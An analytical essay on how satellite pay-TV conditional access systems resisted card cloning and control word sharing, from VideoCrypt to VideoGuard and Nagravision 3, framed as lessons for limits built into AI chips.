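# How later pay-TV access systems resisted card cloning, and which lessons apply to limits built into AI chips

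## How satellite pay-TV is locked, and why early cards could be copied

A satellite pay-TV signal reaches every dish under the satellite's beam, but only paying subscribers can watch it. The operator encrypts the broadcast and gives each subscriber the means to decrypt it, usually a smart card (a plastic card containing a small processor and memory) that slots into the subscriber's receiver, or set-top box. The keys, messages and hardware that control who can watch make up a conditional access system. The system also lets operators respect territorial rights. For example, a broadcaster that has bought a film for Poland alone has to block German viewers who can receive the same satellite.

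During the 1990s, pirates copied one generation of pay-TV cards after another and sold the copies. Some systems that came into use from the early 2000s then went for years without a widely sold copy. This contrast matters for AI governance because some proposals rely on limits built into AI chips. Like pay-TV operators, the designers of such limits would have to protect a device held by someone who may want to break its lock.

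### From the broadcaster to the screen

The operator scrambles the picture and sound before transmission. Digital systems do this by encrypting them with a short secret key, the control word, which every receiver showing the channel needs at the same time. In *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems*, Roelse (2013) of Irdeto, a supplier of conditional access systems, gave the usual lifetime of a control word as 5 to 10 seconds. Frequent changes limit the harm when a key leaks, according to *Conditional-access systems for digital broadcasting* (2016), a recommendation from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

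The operator can send new control words to the receivers only through the broadcast, so it encrypts each one with a service key and sends it alongside the picture in an entitlement control message (ECM). All authorised cards share the service key, which lasts much longer than a control word. The ECM also lists the rights a viewer needs for the programme. The operator uses a separate message, the entitlement management message (EMM), to grant or withdraw a card's rights. An EMM can also deliver a new service key, encrypted under that card's own key.

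If E(k, x) stands for x encrypted under key k, CW for the control word, SK for the service key and Kᵢ for the individual key of card i, the signal contains:

- E(CW, picture and sound), the scrambled programme;
- E(SK, CW and viewing conditions), the ECM;
- E(Kᵢ, SK and rights), the EMM for card i.

The receiver picks the messages out of the signal and passes them to the card. The card decrypts its EMM with Kᵢ and stores the rights and the service key, SK. When an ECM arrives, the card compares the stored rights with the viewing conditions. If they match, it uses SK to decrypt the control word and sends it to the receiver, whose descrambling chip restores the picture. If they don't, the card returns nothing useful. But the comparison is only a step in the card's software, so anyone who has SK and knows how the system uses it can skip the comparison and decrypt the control word.

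Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, says pay-TV systems kept their secrets on a removable card because of cost. Descrambling video took an expensive custom chip, which manufacturers could make in bulk and which could stay in the home for years. The secrets went on a cheap card that the operator could replace by post if its security was broken. The EBU's *Functional model of a conditional access system* (1995), written for European public broadcasters, also lists replacing the card as a way to recover from piracy. The ability to restore security after a break by replacing a part or its keys is usually called renewability.

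### What one-way broadcasting rules out

A satellite dish receives signals but does not transmit them. Some receivers also have a telephone or internet connection, but an operator cannot count on one, and Roelse assumes that none exists. Without one, the operator cannot check which card is in a receiver, whether the card is genuine, or whether the last message arrived. The operator also cannot detect a pirate receiver remotely, because it sends nothing back.

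Messages to cards also take up capacity on the shared signal that the operator would rather use for television, so it cannot encrypt every control word separately for every subscriber. Authorised cards therefore share a service key, which makes that key worth stealing.

Because capacity was scarce, operators mostly sent messages to the subscribers they wanted to cut off and let all other cards run. Anderson puts the capacity of early systems at around ten messages a second and estimates that sending permission to each of five million subscribers would have taken over a week. (At exactly ten a second, it would take just under six days.) A subscriber who kept the cut-off message from reaching the card could cancel the subscription and go on watching. Hobbyists wrote "blocker" programs to do this. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) reports that on some early cards, tape over the contact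 that supplied the voltage for writing to memory had the same effect. Cards did not acknowledge messages, so the operator never found out that one had been blocked.

### Cloning and control word sharing

Cloning means making a working copy or emulation of a card from secrets extracted from a genuine one. The pirate needs the keys and also the algorithm, if the operator has kept it secret. Extracting them may take a laboratory, but it only has to be done once. Every copy then works without a subscription or a connection to anything except the receiver. It opens all the channels that the stolen secrets protect until the operator changes the keys or the cards.

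In control word sharing, a pirate with a genuine subscription taps the control words as they pass from card to receiver and sends them to other receivers in real time, without extracting the card's secrets. Those receivers already get the scrambled picture from the satellite, so they need only the control words to unscramble it. The pirate needs a live subscription, a link that delivers each control word before it expires, and receivers that accept control words from outside. Customers get only the channels on that subscription, and only while the feed runs. Sending out new cards does not stop this by itself, because the pirate can subscribe again and tap the new card. But the whole feed depends on one or a few cards, and an operator who identifies them can switch them off.

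The designers of DVB, the European standard for digital television, deliberately left the control word unprotected between card and descrambler. Farncombe's *Towards a Replacement for the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (2009), a consultancy's white paper, gives two reasons. The industry assumed that a control word would expire before a thief could get it to another receiver, and an open interface let one receiver design work with several suppliers' cards. Always-on broadband later made it possible to deliver control words before they expired. By 2009 Farncombe had found a website advertising a feed of control words from £20 a month, but had not verified the offer. In many systems the card now encrypts control words for its own receiver with a pairing key, as Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) describes.

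Someone can also copy and stream the picture after the receiver has lawfully descrambled it. TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip* predicted that this would replace control word sharing as the main threat, as sharing had replaced cloning. Today's illegal internet television services, such as the 57 described in Markovic (2026), *Police disrupt 57 illegal IPTV services and trace €26 million in crypto*, are therefore poor evidence about the strength of cards.

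### VideoCrypt

Early cards were open to both attacks. The best publicly documented example is VideoCrypt, a system supplied by News Datacom (later called NDS). Its largest user was the British satellite broadcaster BSkyB. Markus Kuhn, then a student in Germany and later a computer scientist at Cambridge, collected what outsiders had learned about VideoCrypt.

VideoCrypt scrambled an analogue picture under digital control. The station cut each line of the picture at one of 256 points and swapped the two pieces, but left the sound unscrambled. *Some technical details about Videocrypt* (Kuhn, 1996) describes how the decoder found the cut points. Several times a second, the station sent a 32-byte message hidden in the invisible first lines of the picture. About every 2.5 seconds, the card ran one of these messages through a secret function and returned a 60-bit control word, which the decoder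 used to generate the cut points for the next 2.5 seconds.

The card therefore calculated the control word from the messages, whereas a modern ECM contains it in encrypted form. Anderson writes the rule for systems of this kind as CW = MAC(K; ECM₁, ECM₂, ECM₃, ECM₄), where MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only a holder of the key K can compute. All decoders on a channel needed the same 60 bits, so all cards for that channel contained the same K and the same function. Only the card's software enforced the subscriber's rights, by returning or withholding the control word.

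The same function also produced the four-byte signature in each message, which showed the card that the message came from the station. The signature was an intermediate result of the calculation that produced the control word, so anyone who had the function could also sign messages. With some knowledge of the message format, they could switch on cards that the operator had switched off.

In early 1993 someone obtained the function. Kuhn did not know whether an insider had leaked it or an outsider had read it out of a card's memory. Most VideoCrypt stations used the same algorithm and differed only in a 32-byte table of keys, so the damage went well beyond one broadcaster. Pirates were soon selling clone cards made from a small circuit board and a cheap general-purpose microcontroller. The clones calculated the 60-bit answers but left out everything to do with activation, deactivation and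 pay-per-view, so an ordinary deactivation message had no effect on them. Some pirates used no card and instead put the function into a reprogrammed chip inside the decoder.

BSkyB and News Datacom responded by broadcasting unusual messages that made the clones fail. The clone software imitated a genuine card only partially, so it reacted slightly differently to these messages. The pirates found and fixed the bugs each time without much trouble. A later generation of card could treat part of a message as a command to jump to obscure parts of its own machine code, which made it harder to imitate correctly. Anderson counts this among the operators' more effective tricks because it changed the behaviour of cards already in people's homes.

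Replacing the cards worked better. BSkyB switched to a new function with its series 09 cards on 18 May 1994 and to another with series 10 on 31 October 1995, and on both days every clone stopped working. The first switch may have been rushed. A counter in the broadcast messages that normally gave the month jumped from May to August 1994, so Kuhn thought the operator had probably planned the change for August. But pirates came back after each new card, within months according to Anderson, and operators did not want to replace cards more than once a year because a new card cost several dollars per subscriber and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month. By mid-1995 BSkyB was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin.

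Issuing new cards could not fix one weakness. The messages between card and decoder were identical in every home tuned to the channel, because the decoder added nothing of its own, so an answer from one card worked in every decoder. The answers also took up little data, at 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, or 24 bits a second. Kuhn's lecture slides, *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, list live sharing by wire or radio as an old proposal that nobody had put into practice. Delayed sharing was common. One cardholder logged the answers during an episode of *Star Trek* and put the file on a web page; other people recorded the scrambled episode on videotape and played it back through the decoder, with a PC feeding in the logged answers. Anderson calls this a minor nuisance to the industry, because few viewers would buy or build the adapter. As long as home connections were slow and cloned cards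 were easy to buy, pirates had little reason to develop sharing further.

VideoCrypt included a test meant to expose false cards, the Fiat-Shamir protocol, in which a card proves that it holds a secret number S without revealing it. The decoder has a public value V, equal to S² mod N, where N is the product of two large primes. The card picks a random R and sends X = R² mod N. The decoder replies with a bit Q. If Q is 0, the card returns Y = R, and if Q is 1, it returns Y = R·S mod N. The decoder then checks that Y² equals X (for Q = 0) or X·V (for Q = 1) mod N. A card without S can prepare for one value of Q but not both, so it fails about half the time and is soon detected, provided that X is new in every round.

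The first generation of decoders did not reject cards that failed the check. Decoders that did check had no memory to store earlier values of X, so a pirate card could replay one recorded set of values forever. Even a sound version of the check would have done little against live sharing, because the bit Q came from the broadcaster, and if all decoders received the same bit, one genuine card's replies would have worked in all of them.

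### How the secrets left the chip, and what Kuhn concluded

All of this assumes that someone can get secrets out of a card. Anderson and Kuhn start from the fact that a pay-TV pirate can buy as many cards as he likes and work on them undisturbed, whereas a bank keeps its security modules in a guarded computer room. They exposed working smart card chips with about $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. Better-equipped pirates used a focused ion beam, which can cut and redraw a chip's wiring, to disconnect most of the processor and read the whole memory through a single probe. Such a machine cost several million dollars, but chip companies rented out time on one. A senior official at a government agency who read a draft of the paper confirmed that a capable opponent will get at a chip's contents and that "at most one can impose cost and delay".

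Some attacks did not require opening the chip. Kuhn broke the Dallas DS5002FP, a security processor used in some pay-TV systems, by feeding it chosen encrypted instructions and watching what it did. A European government agency had described the chip as the most secure processor of its kind on general sale. The work took less than three months and required a PC and about $300 of other equipment.

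Kuhn's slides end with a list of lessons. The best known is that pirates will reverse-engineer any security chip "within weeks" if they see a chance of a million dollars in profit. He considered the smart cards of the day unfit to hold secrets common to all cards. He advised designers to plan from the start for routine recovery through countermeasures, new keys and replaceable modules, and he sketched a scheme for getting new keys to the cards that pirates had not opened. He also advised operators to expect to buy and take apart pirate devices routinely. Obscure code and customised processors would delay pirates by a few days, he thought, and designers would do better to follow Kerckhoffs' principle, under which a system stays secure when everything about it except the key is public. His last lesson was that anyone could eventually restore a scrambled analogue picture without a key, by trying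 all 256 cut points on each line and keeping the one that best matched the line above. Encrypting a digital picture in full prevents this.

"Within weeks" is probably too fast for VideoCrypt itself. In 1996 Kuhn wrote that it took pirates a long time to get each new function, and he called the system "very secure" because the operator could always send out new cards. He did not account for the cost of those cards. Weeks is more plausible as an estimate of the laboratory work alone, since researchers at Cambridge reverse-engineered Intel's 80386, a far larger chip than the one in a smart card, in two weeks. Pirates could also afford the work. Chris Cary, a British pirate who sold forged Sky cards through Ireland, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer the design.

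But the estimate depends on the profit, and the profit from VideoCrypt was large because the function and keys in any single card worked for every decoder on the channel. Cary could spread his $105,000 over as many forgeries as he could sell. If each card's secrets had worked in only one receiver, he would have had to pay for a new extraction for each customer. Anderson and Kuhn advise engineers to make sure that the loss of a moderate number of devices is not a disaster for the whole system, but with VideoCrypt the loss of one card was enough to cause one.

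## How long the later systems held, and against which attacks

Most claims that card cloning ended are about two families of conditional access system, VideoGuard and Nagravision. VideoGuard was the digital system from NDS, which had supplied VideoCrypt. NDS's rival, the Swiss Kudelski Group, sold several generations of Nagravision, of which Nagravision 3 has the good reputation. Neither system ended piracy, but the claim that for years nobody sold a working copy or emulation of their cards is worth checking.

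It isn't obvious when to start counting those years. An operator that issues a new card has to keep the old keys working until its subscribers have switched. Until then, pirates who hold the old card's secrets can keep watching, so they have little reason to attack the new card. The new card's survival between the first mailing and the switch-off of the old keys is therefore weak evidence that it is strong.

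### DirecTV's 2002 card

DirecTV, the largest satellite broadcaster in the United States, had used NDS cards since its 1994 launch. By 2002 it had a serious piracy problem. One dealer, Martin Mullen, later admitted to a scheme that distributed thousands of illegal cards in the United States and Canada through more than 100 sub-dealers.

DirecTV started mailing its fourth-generation cards in April 2002. According to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*, it planned to send more than 15 million cards in six months, at a cost of "several tens of millions of dollars". Subscribers with more than one receiver had to put each new card in the receiver it was meant for, which suggests DirecTV was pairing cards with receivers.

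The replacement took more than four times as long as planned. DIRECTV Holdings said in its annual report for 2003 (*Form 10-K*) that it was still sending out the more advanced cards and expected to finish by the end of June 2004. The new card therefore faced its full test only from about the middle of that year. In December 2004, DirecTV announced that its current NDS cards "have not been hacked" (Widescreen Review, *Satellite Television Pirate Sentenced To Seven Years By A Federal Judge*, 2004), but by then the full test had lasted only about six months.

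NDS Group gave stronger evidence later, when it told investors in its *Form 10-K* for the year to June 2008 that the security of its cards "has not been compromised in recent years". DirecTV was its largest customer, so if "recent years" goes back to 2004, DirecTV's cards went about four years without being cloned after the old cards were gone.

It is unclear how much of the new card's design came from DirecTV and how much from NDS. DirecTV was taking its card technology in-house when the mailing began, and its spokesman told Next TV that DirecTV's engineers were largely responsible for the design. But in its announcement that week, carried in Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002), DirecTV called the card a "joint design effort" with NDS. In September 2002 DirecTV sued NDS for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, and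 NDS filed its own claims against DirecTV and a chip manufacturer.

No court ruled on who had designed what. News Corporation, which controlled NDS, bought 34% of DirecTV's parent company in December 2003, and the lawsuit ended with all claims on both sides dismissed. DirecTV signed a new six-year contract with NDS in March 2004, and NDS then resumed card shipments, according to informitv's *NDS reports results* (2004). The 2002 card may have been good, but it is not clear evidence that NDS's design methods worked.

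### Sky's digital service in the UK

BSkyB launched its digital satellite service in 1998 with VideoGuard in place of VideoCrypt. It replaced its subscribers' cards in 2002–03 and again between April and June 2009. Some people suspected that the first generation of cards was close to being broken when BSkyB withdrew it, but no clone of either the first or second generation is known. The second generation lasted about six years, compared with 17 months for BSkyB's series 09 VideoCrypt cards.

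Hobbyists worked out enough of VideoGuard to use a genuine subscriber's card in third-party receivers such as the Linux-based Dreambox. This gave subscribers only the channels they had already paid for, so it wasn't cloning. But BSkyB didn't control these receivers, so an owner could pass the card's control words on to other people. The cards issued in 2009 reportedly closed this gap.

Some accounts date a break of VideoGuard in the UK to February 2014 because of a BBC investigation, which is good evidence that people were stealing Sky's channels but not that anyone had broken the card. Undercover reporters bought set-top boxes, one of them for £150, that opened all of Sky's film and sports channels. They also filmed a dish installer who boasted of 150 customers and almost £20,000 a year. According to a picture caption in the BBC's *Pirated Sky TV sold for £10 a month*, the boxes "stream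 encryption codes from the internet", which a box with a cloned card inside would not normally need to do. The caption describes control word sharing, and the BBC did not mention a copied card. A box that emulated a card and fetched fresh service keys online would also fit the caption, but sharing control words from a hidden subscription was a much cheaper way to get the same result.

### Nagravision 3 at Dish Network and Virgin Media

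Dish Network, DirecTV's main satellite competitor, had a worse problem in the mid-2000s. Its pirates often watched without a card by buying a "free-to-air" receiver, a box sold for watching unencrypted channels, and downloading software that made it imitate a Dish card. Plagiarism Today's *The Strange History of Dish Network's Pirate Channel* quotes a Carmel Group estimate that about 2 million households were watching Dish illegally in 2006.

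Dish announced in late 2007 that it would ship new cards with Nagravision 3. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (2010) described how Jung Kwak, who imported free-to-air receivers and sold them as Viewsat, tried to get the new encryption broken because it was going to destroy his market. From about March 2008, he and two associates looked for hackers who could do it. Kwak paid for a specialised microscope, gave one contact $20,000 in cash for photographs supposedly showing a dissected Nagravision 3 card, and offered $250,000 for the contents of the card's memory. All three men pleaded guilty in October 2009. The prosecutors did not report anyone earning the reward.

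Dish finished replacing its cards in the second quarter of 2009. The company, which had more than 14 million subscribers, said in DISH Network's *Annual Report* (2010) that this had "re-secured our system". It added that earlier measures had sometimes worked only for short periods and that it expected to replace the cards again.

Pirates were already using another method, control-word sharing. According to DISH Network's *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* (2009), filed that December, a man in Minnesota opened an ordinary residential account on 21 March 2009 and activated four receivers with their cards. Dish said its investigators had confirmed that at least three of them were supplying control words to other people, and alleged that the words went out through an internet server. If these allegations are right, someone was setting up to share Nagravision 3's control words within months of the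 end of the card replacement, and perhaps before it.

The evidence from Europe is thinner. Virgin Media, a British cable operator, moved from the first digital version of Nagravision to Nagravision 3 during 2009 and 2010. When the BBC asked Virgin, Sky and BT in 2014 how much hacked television they encountered, all three refused to answer.

| Deployment | New cards | Clone on sale | Other bypass | Who says so |
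|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirecTV, fourth-generation card | Mailed from April 2002; completion expected by mid-2004 | No, as of mid-2008 | No dated case | Widescreen Review, quoting DirecTV; NDS Group |
| Sky digital, UK | 1998; replaced 2002–03 and 2009 | No, as of mid-2008 | Genuine cards in third-party receivers by 2009; control word sharing by 2014 | NDS Group on clones; BBC on sharing |
| Dish, Nagravision 3 | Announced late 2007; completed by mid-2009 | No report by March 2010 | Control word sharing, alleged in December 2009 | DISH Network |
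| Virgin Media, Nagravision 3 | 2009–10 | Unknown | Unknown | Virgin gave the BBC no figures |

### Piracy without clones

A US federal court ruling published by Justia describes how the pirates changed their method. They had loaded free-to-air receivers with software that imitated a genuine card. Dish could defeat this by routinely changing its decryption keys, which left the receivers with out-of-date ones. The pirates then connected the receivers to the internet, where a server attached to several genuine cards supplied each new key. The trade called this internet key sharing. According to The Conversation's *Pay TV smartcard hacking*, tens or hundreds of people might share one subscription this way.

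By 2014 Kudelski's Nagra division was acknowledging, in an announcement carried by SatNews (2014), that control word sharing had had "a significant negative impact" on pay-TV companies. Nagra blamed the long-standing split between the card that decrypts the control word and the receiver chip that uses it. It introduced a single chip that did both jobs, with Dish as the first customer. A senior vice president called the earlier contest with the pirates "a cat-and-mouse game". Nagra had a reason to exaggerate the old problem because it was selling a new product, but a vendor has little to gain from inventing a weakness in systems it has already sold.

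More recent cases mostly involve neither cards nor control words. In February 2026 the City of London Police's *Four arrested in Manchester as PIPCU dismantle £750k illegal IPTV operation* (2026) described the seizure of ten servers after Sky reported an illegal streaming service. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Dish Network L.L.C. v. Fraifer* (2026) recounts an April 2026 US appeal court ruling on businesses that captured Arabic-language channels, re-encoded them and streamed them to American customers without permission from Dish, the rights holder.

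These cases contain no sign of a cloned VideoGuard or Nagravision 3 card, but pirates who restream don't need one.

### How much the "never hacked" claims are worth

Almost everyone who vouched for these cards had money at stake. NDS, for example, won customers through its reputation for security. In 2004 the Scandinavian broadcaster Viasat switched to NDS after losing millions of euros to piracy. Satellite Today's *NDS Hopes To Conclude New DirecTV Deal* (2004) quotes a speaker who claimed that no platform had changed supplier because of piracy before, and who expected others to follow.

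NDS's biggest customers had ties to its majority owner, News Corporation, so their statements about its security were not independent either. In its 2008 filing, NDS said that DirecTV, BSkyB and Sky Italia together provided about 58% of its revenue. News Corporation owned about 72% of NDS, all of Sky Italia and 39% of BSkyB, and had held a large stake in DirecTV until February 2008. It was DirecTV's largest shareholder in December 2004, when DirecTV said that its cards were unhacked.

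Even so, there is good reason to believe NDS's 2008 statement, because it was bad news for the company, which earned much of its money by selling cards. NDS told investors that because nobody had compromised the cards, some customers had delayed or restricted plans to replace them, had negotiated new contract terms to match, and would bring in less revenue in future. A few months later, Satellite Today's *NDS Sees Revenue, Profits Fall* (2008) reported that quarterly revenue had fallen by 11% and operating profit by 56%. Chief executive Abe Peled blamed volume discounts, customers' new policies on replacing cards, and the reuse of old ones. Operators losing subscribers to cloned cards would have wanted new cards sooner, so the customers' decision to wait is better evidence than a press release, although some of them may just have been saving money.

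NDS also changed how it described its practice. In its annual report for the year to June 2005, reproduced by CapEdge, it said it provided customers with "periodic replacement smart cards". By 2008 it said it "may" provide a new generation "from time to time". Both reports also mention electronic countermeasures, sent over the air when necessary, that altered genuine cards so that counterfeits stopped working. NDS did not say how often it had used them. A clone that worked for a few weeks before a countermeasure disabled it might never have counted as a compromise.

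NDS's statement that nobody had compromised the security of its smart cards covered only the cards. Elsewhere in the same filing, it warned investors that people could steal channels by counterfeiting the card "or otherwise thwarting the security features" of the system. Control word sharing is an attack of the second kind, so the statement could be true even while thousands of people watched through somebody else's card.

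Dish warned shareholders in its filings that pirates had compromised its encryption in the past and might do so again. A filing by its sister company, EchoStar, contains nearly the same sentence. Lawyers put such warnings into annual reports as a precaution and leave them in. Because the warning is true of the years before 2009, it cannot be used to date a later break.

The best source, NDS's annual reports, stops after 2008. News Corporation and a private equity firm, Permira, took NDS off the stock market, and the company no longer had to publish reports of that kind. Cisco bought it in 2012 and later spun the business off as Synamedia. The evidence for VideoGuard is fairly good for about four years, from 2004 to 2008. For the longer record, the evidence is mainly the absence of reported clones. The absence is informative because pirates who sell a product have to advertise it, and operators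 buy what they find. But a group that had extracted a card's secrets and used them only to run its own server would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### Other explanations for the end of cloning

The features credited with stopping the cloners, such as pairing and frequent key changes, arrived while several other things were also changing.

The chip in the card also changed. NDS designed its own card chips and told investors in 2008 that its improvements included functions that hindered unauthorised duplication, and that very few manufacturers could make the chips. A chip that was harder to attack would explain why extracting secrets became more expensive, even if pairing and key changes had no effect. The two explanations are difficult to separate because a new generation of card normally brought a new chip, new software and new keys to every home at once, and operators had no reason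 to change them one at a time.

But harder chips did not keep everyone out. EchoStar, then Dish's parent company, sued NDS in 2003, claiming that hacking information spread over the internet had caused the wave of piracy against Dish. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reports trial testimony that NDS engineers in Haifa had reverse-engineered satellite television cards. This doesn't mean that NDS published the results, but it does show that a well-equipped laboratory could reverse-engineer cards of that period. If pirates had been relying on secrets leaked from such laboratories, cloning could also have declined because the leaks stopped.

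Legal action may also help explain how long the later systems held, since penalties in the United States were heavy. Mullen was sentenced to seven years in prison in 2004 and ordered to pay DirecTV and an NDS subsidiary $24 million, and Kwak got 18 months in 2010. A judge then held Kwak's company, Viewtech, liable for selling more than 1 million receivers. Satellite Today's *EchoStar, Dish Network Win Two Key Court Decisions in Ongoing Lawsuits* (2011) notes that the law set damages of at least $200 for each receiver. Sonicview, another seller of free-to-air receivers, had to pay $65 million, according to Satellite Today (2012).

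These cases probably helped, especially by removing the companies that would have paid for the next attack, but they don't explain why cloning in particular went away. Dish was losing money to about 2 million households in 2006, two years after Mullen's sentence. It later sued people for sharing control words and for restreaming channels, yet both practices survived. The lawsuits against Viewtech and Sonicview did not end until well after Nagravision 3 had taken effect. According to a forum's copy of Ars Technica's *FBI charges satellite descramblers under DMCA*, the indictment against Kwak said that the new encryption had already "dramatically" reduced sales of his receivers.

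The third possibility is that pirates stopped cloning because they had found something easier. This is the most serious challenge to the cards' reputation, since cards that nobody tries to clone will look impossible to clone. It fits the period after 2009 well. By then, a pirate with broadband could take out a monthly Dish subscription instead of attempting laboratory work that might fail.

This explanation fits the earlier years less well, because in 2004 few homes had the internet connections that card sharing needed. DirecTV's pirates would have had to give up, subscribe or switch to another service. Some may have chosen Dish, which sold similar channels to the same public and was much easier to steal from. If so, DirecTV's card only had to be harder to break than Dish's.

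Kwak's case is the best evidence that the difficulty was real. In 2008 he wanted the contents of the card rather than an easier method. He had a business built on more than a million receivers to protect, and he was offering more than twice what Chris Cary had paid to have the Sky card reverse-engineered. Kuhn thought a million dollars was enough to get any chip opened within weeks, and a working emulation of Nagravision 3 would have been worth far more than that to Kwak. Yet no emulation was on sale when Dish switched its last subscribers to the new card, more than a year after he started looking. His arrest ended the attempt, so it is unclear whether a determined buyer would have succeeded in three or five years.

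## Tying the card to one receiver

Pairing ties each card to one receiver, so that control words intercepted between the two are useless anywhere else. Operators adopted it mainly to stop control word sharing. Its effect on cloning, which people also credit it with ending, can only have been indirect, because it protects the connection but not the secrets inside the card.

### How both ends get the key

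The receiver's descrambling chip leaves the factory with a public serial number and a secret root key. Roelse (2020), in *Receiver software protection*, an Irdeto patent, describes the usual way of using them. The chip maker gives the conditional access supplier a list that matches serial numbers to root keys. When a household activates its subscription, the operator records which card belongs with which receiver. It then chooses a pairing key for the two and sends both copies in one EMM. If P is the pairing key, Kᵢ the individual key of card i and Rⱼ the root key of receiver j, the message contains:

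- E(Kᵢ, P), the copy for the card;
- E(Rⱼ, P), the copy for the receiver's chip, which the card passes on.

The card still uses the service key to decrypt each control word, but it now encrypts the control word with P before sending it to the receiver. No other receiver has P, so none can recover the control word. The chip never has to reply to the operator, so pairing works over a one-way satellite link.

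In this arrangement the access supplier holds the root key of every receiver. *Mechanism for protecting the transfer of digital content* (Candelore 2013), a Sony patent filed in 2003, leaves the root keys with the receiver's manufacturer instead. The operator sends the manufacturer's server the receiver's serial number and a short string that identifies, among other things, the broadcaster and its access supplier. The server encrypts the string with that receiver's root key and returns the result, which is the pairing key. The operator then broadcasts the string, and the receiver's chip encrypts it with its own copy of the root key to get the same pairing key. If the subscriber moves the card to another receiver, the operator can send the card a new key in an EMM.

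### What a thief gets from two households

Suppose the Browns and the Greens are watching the same channel and the current control word is 42. Without pairing, both cards send 42 to their receivers. A thief who taps either card gets 42 and can send it to anyone with a dish.

Now suppose the operator has paired both cards. The Browns' pairing key is 17 and the Greens' is 85. As a toy cipher, each card adds its pairing key to the control word and keeps the last two digits:

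| Household | Pairing key | Card's output | What its own receiver recovers | What the other receiver recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browns | 17 | 59 | 42 | 74 |
| Greens | 85 | 27 | 42 | 10 |

A thief who taps the Browns' card gets 59. If he sends it to the Greens' receiver, the receiver subtracts 85, gets 74, and the picture stays scrambled. Tapping the Greens' card is equally pointless. (In this toy cipher, anyone who knew 42 and 59 could work out the Browns' key. Real systems use ciphers such as AES, which don't allow that.)

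But the control word is still 42 in both homes. If the thief learns the Browns' pairing key, he can keep tapping their card, turn each output back into the control word and sell it to everyone. Rambus' *Robust security against control word sharing* (2015) warns that a single stolen pairing key can supply many pirate viewers this way. An operator with a million paired receivers therefore has to keep all million pairing keys secret.

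Pairing can also stop a pirate's customers from watching stolen channels on the operator's own receivers. Suppose the Greens cancel their subscription and buy a feed of control words from a pirate. Their receiver needs 27, and a pirate who knows only 42 cannot compute 27 without their pairing key. Roelse points out that if the designer instead encrypts control words with the receiver's public key, anyone can encrypt a stolen control word for it, so the receiver must also check who sent the message. In either case, the pirate's customers can buy a different receiver that accepts unencrypted control words.

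### A number check, a software link and a chip link

"Pairing" can mean much less than this. In its weakest form, the card or the receiver's software only compares serial numbers, and the card sends the control word unencrypted. If the card makes the check, it won't work in a receiver that reports the wrong number, but a different receiver can report the expected one. If the receiver's software makes the check, anyone who can alter that software can remove it. A thief can also tap the card while it is in its proper receiver and read the control word without defeating the check.

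A stronger version encrypts the connection but leaves the receiver's software to decrypt the control word. Kahn and Levy (2005) call this weak pairing in *Method and apparatus for controlling paired operation of a conditional access module*, a DirecTV patent application with a first filing in September 2001. It defeats a thief who only taps the connection. But the software has to handle both the pairing key and the decrypted control word, so someone who can read the receiver's memory or run their own program on it can get both. The descrambling chip cannot distinguish weak pairing from no pairing, because the software sends it an unencrypted control word in both cases.

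In the strongest form, the encrypted connection ends inside the descrambling chip. The receiver's main processor passes on the encrypted control word but cannot read it. Candelore's descrambler decrypts it in a fixed circuit, with no processor or software that an attacker could reprogram. In Kahn and Levy's design, a security module decrypts the control word and writes it straight into descrambler memory that no other part of the receiver can write to. An attacker who controls all the receiver's software still has to get a key out of the chip or find a flaw in its design.

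Attackers could get the key from many of the chips that operators actually used without probing the silicon, which Candelore had thought necessary. Rambus describes cheaper attacks that leave the chip intact and measure its power consumption, timing or radio emissions while it decrypts. For example, a coil of wire on top of a working chip can pick up enough signal for a computer to find the key. Rambus was selling a hardened circuit to solve this problem, so it had a reason to exaggerate the danger. But it also points out, correctly, that pirates can choose which model of receiver to attack, so the whole system is only as secure as the weakest model still in use. An operator that gives half its customers better boxes gains little protection against sharing until it replaces the other half.

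If a thief has only the pairing key, the operator can recover by sending a new one. Kahn and Levy planned to replace the key both as a routine precaution and after the card's security was broken. But if the thief has the receiver's root key, he can decrypt the new pairing key too, so the operator has to find that receiver and cut it off.

### When the same channel also goes to unpaired receivers

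Operators had practical reasons to leave some receivers unpaired. Kahn and Levy mention that receivers with the new security features might reach customers before cards that supported them. New customers also had to be able to watch promotional channels before activating their cards. Whenever the operator changed pairing keys, some paying customers would not yet have received the new keys.

Pairing doesn't protect a channel if some receivers are still unpaired, because every receiver needs the same control word to unscramble the same picture. If the Browns have a paired receiver and the Greens have an old unpaired one, a thief can get the control word, 42, by tapping the Greens' card, without breaking the Browns' pairing. The same thing can happen when an operator uses two access systems at once. The DVB standard lets several suppliers' systems deliver control words for one encrypted broadcast,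 as Roelse explains, and a leak from any of them opens the channel to everyone.

In Poland, one satellite broadcast served both unpaired receivers and paired ones, which used a system from the supplier Conax. According to *Digital satellite TV platform*, by the research company Security Explorations, the pairing was meant to prevent people from hijacking set-top boxes and sharing programmes without permission. Security Explorations became known for breaking the pairing, partly through flaws in the receivers' STMicroelectronics chips. But for any channel that both kinds of receiver could open, a pirate could tap a card in an unpaired box instead of breaking the pairing.

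Kahn and Levy tried to let an operator mix the two kinds while keeping pairing where it mattered. In their design, part of the control word is a flag that indicates whether the channel requires pairing. If an unencrypted control word arrives with the flag set, the security module changes the flag before passing the control word to the descrambler. Because the flag is part of the key, the descrambler then has the wrong key and the picture stays scrambled, even if the receiver's software has been altered. The operator can turn on the requirement one channel at a time, which limits how many paying customers lose their picture if something goes wrong.

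This would keep DirecTV's own receivers from being misused, but a pirate's receiver doesn't have to contain the security module. If any card sends out the unencrypted control word, a receiver without the module can use it. The operator can prevent this by replacing the last unpaired boxes. Or it can broadcast the channel twice under different control words, which uses satellite capacity that could carry another channel.

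### Why pairing does not stop cloning by itself

Someone who has extracted the service key from a card can get control words directly from the broadcast, without using the connection that pairing protects. One ITU standard for replaceable access systems has separate requirements for pairing and for countermeasures against cloning.

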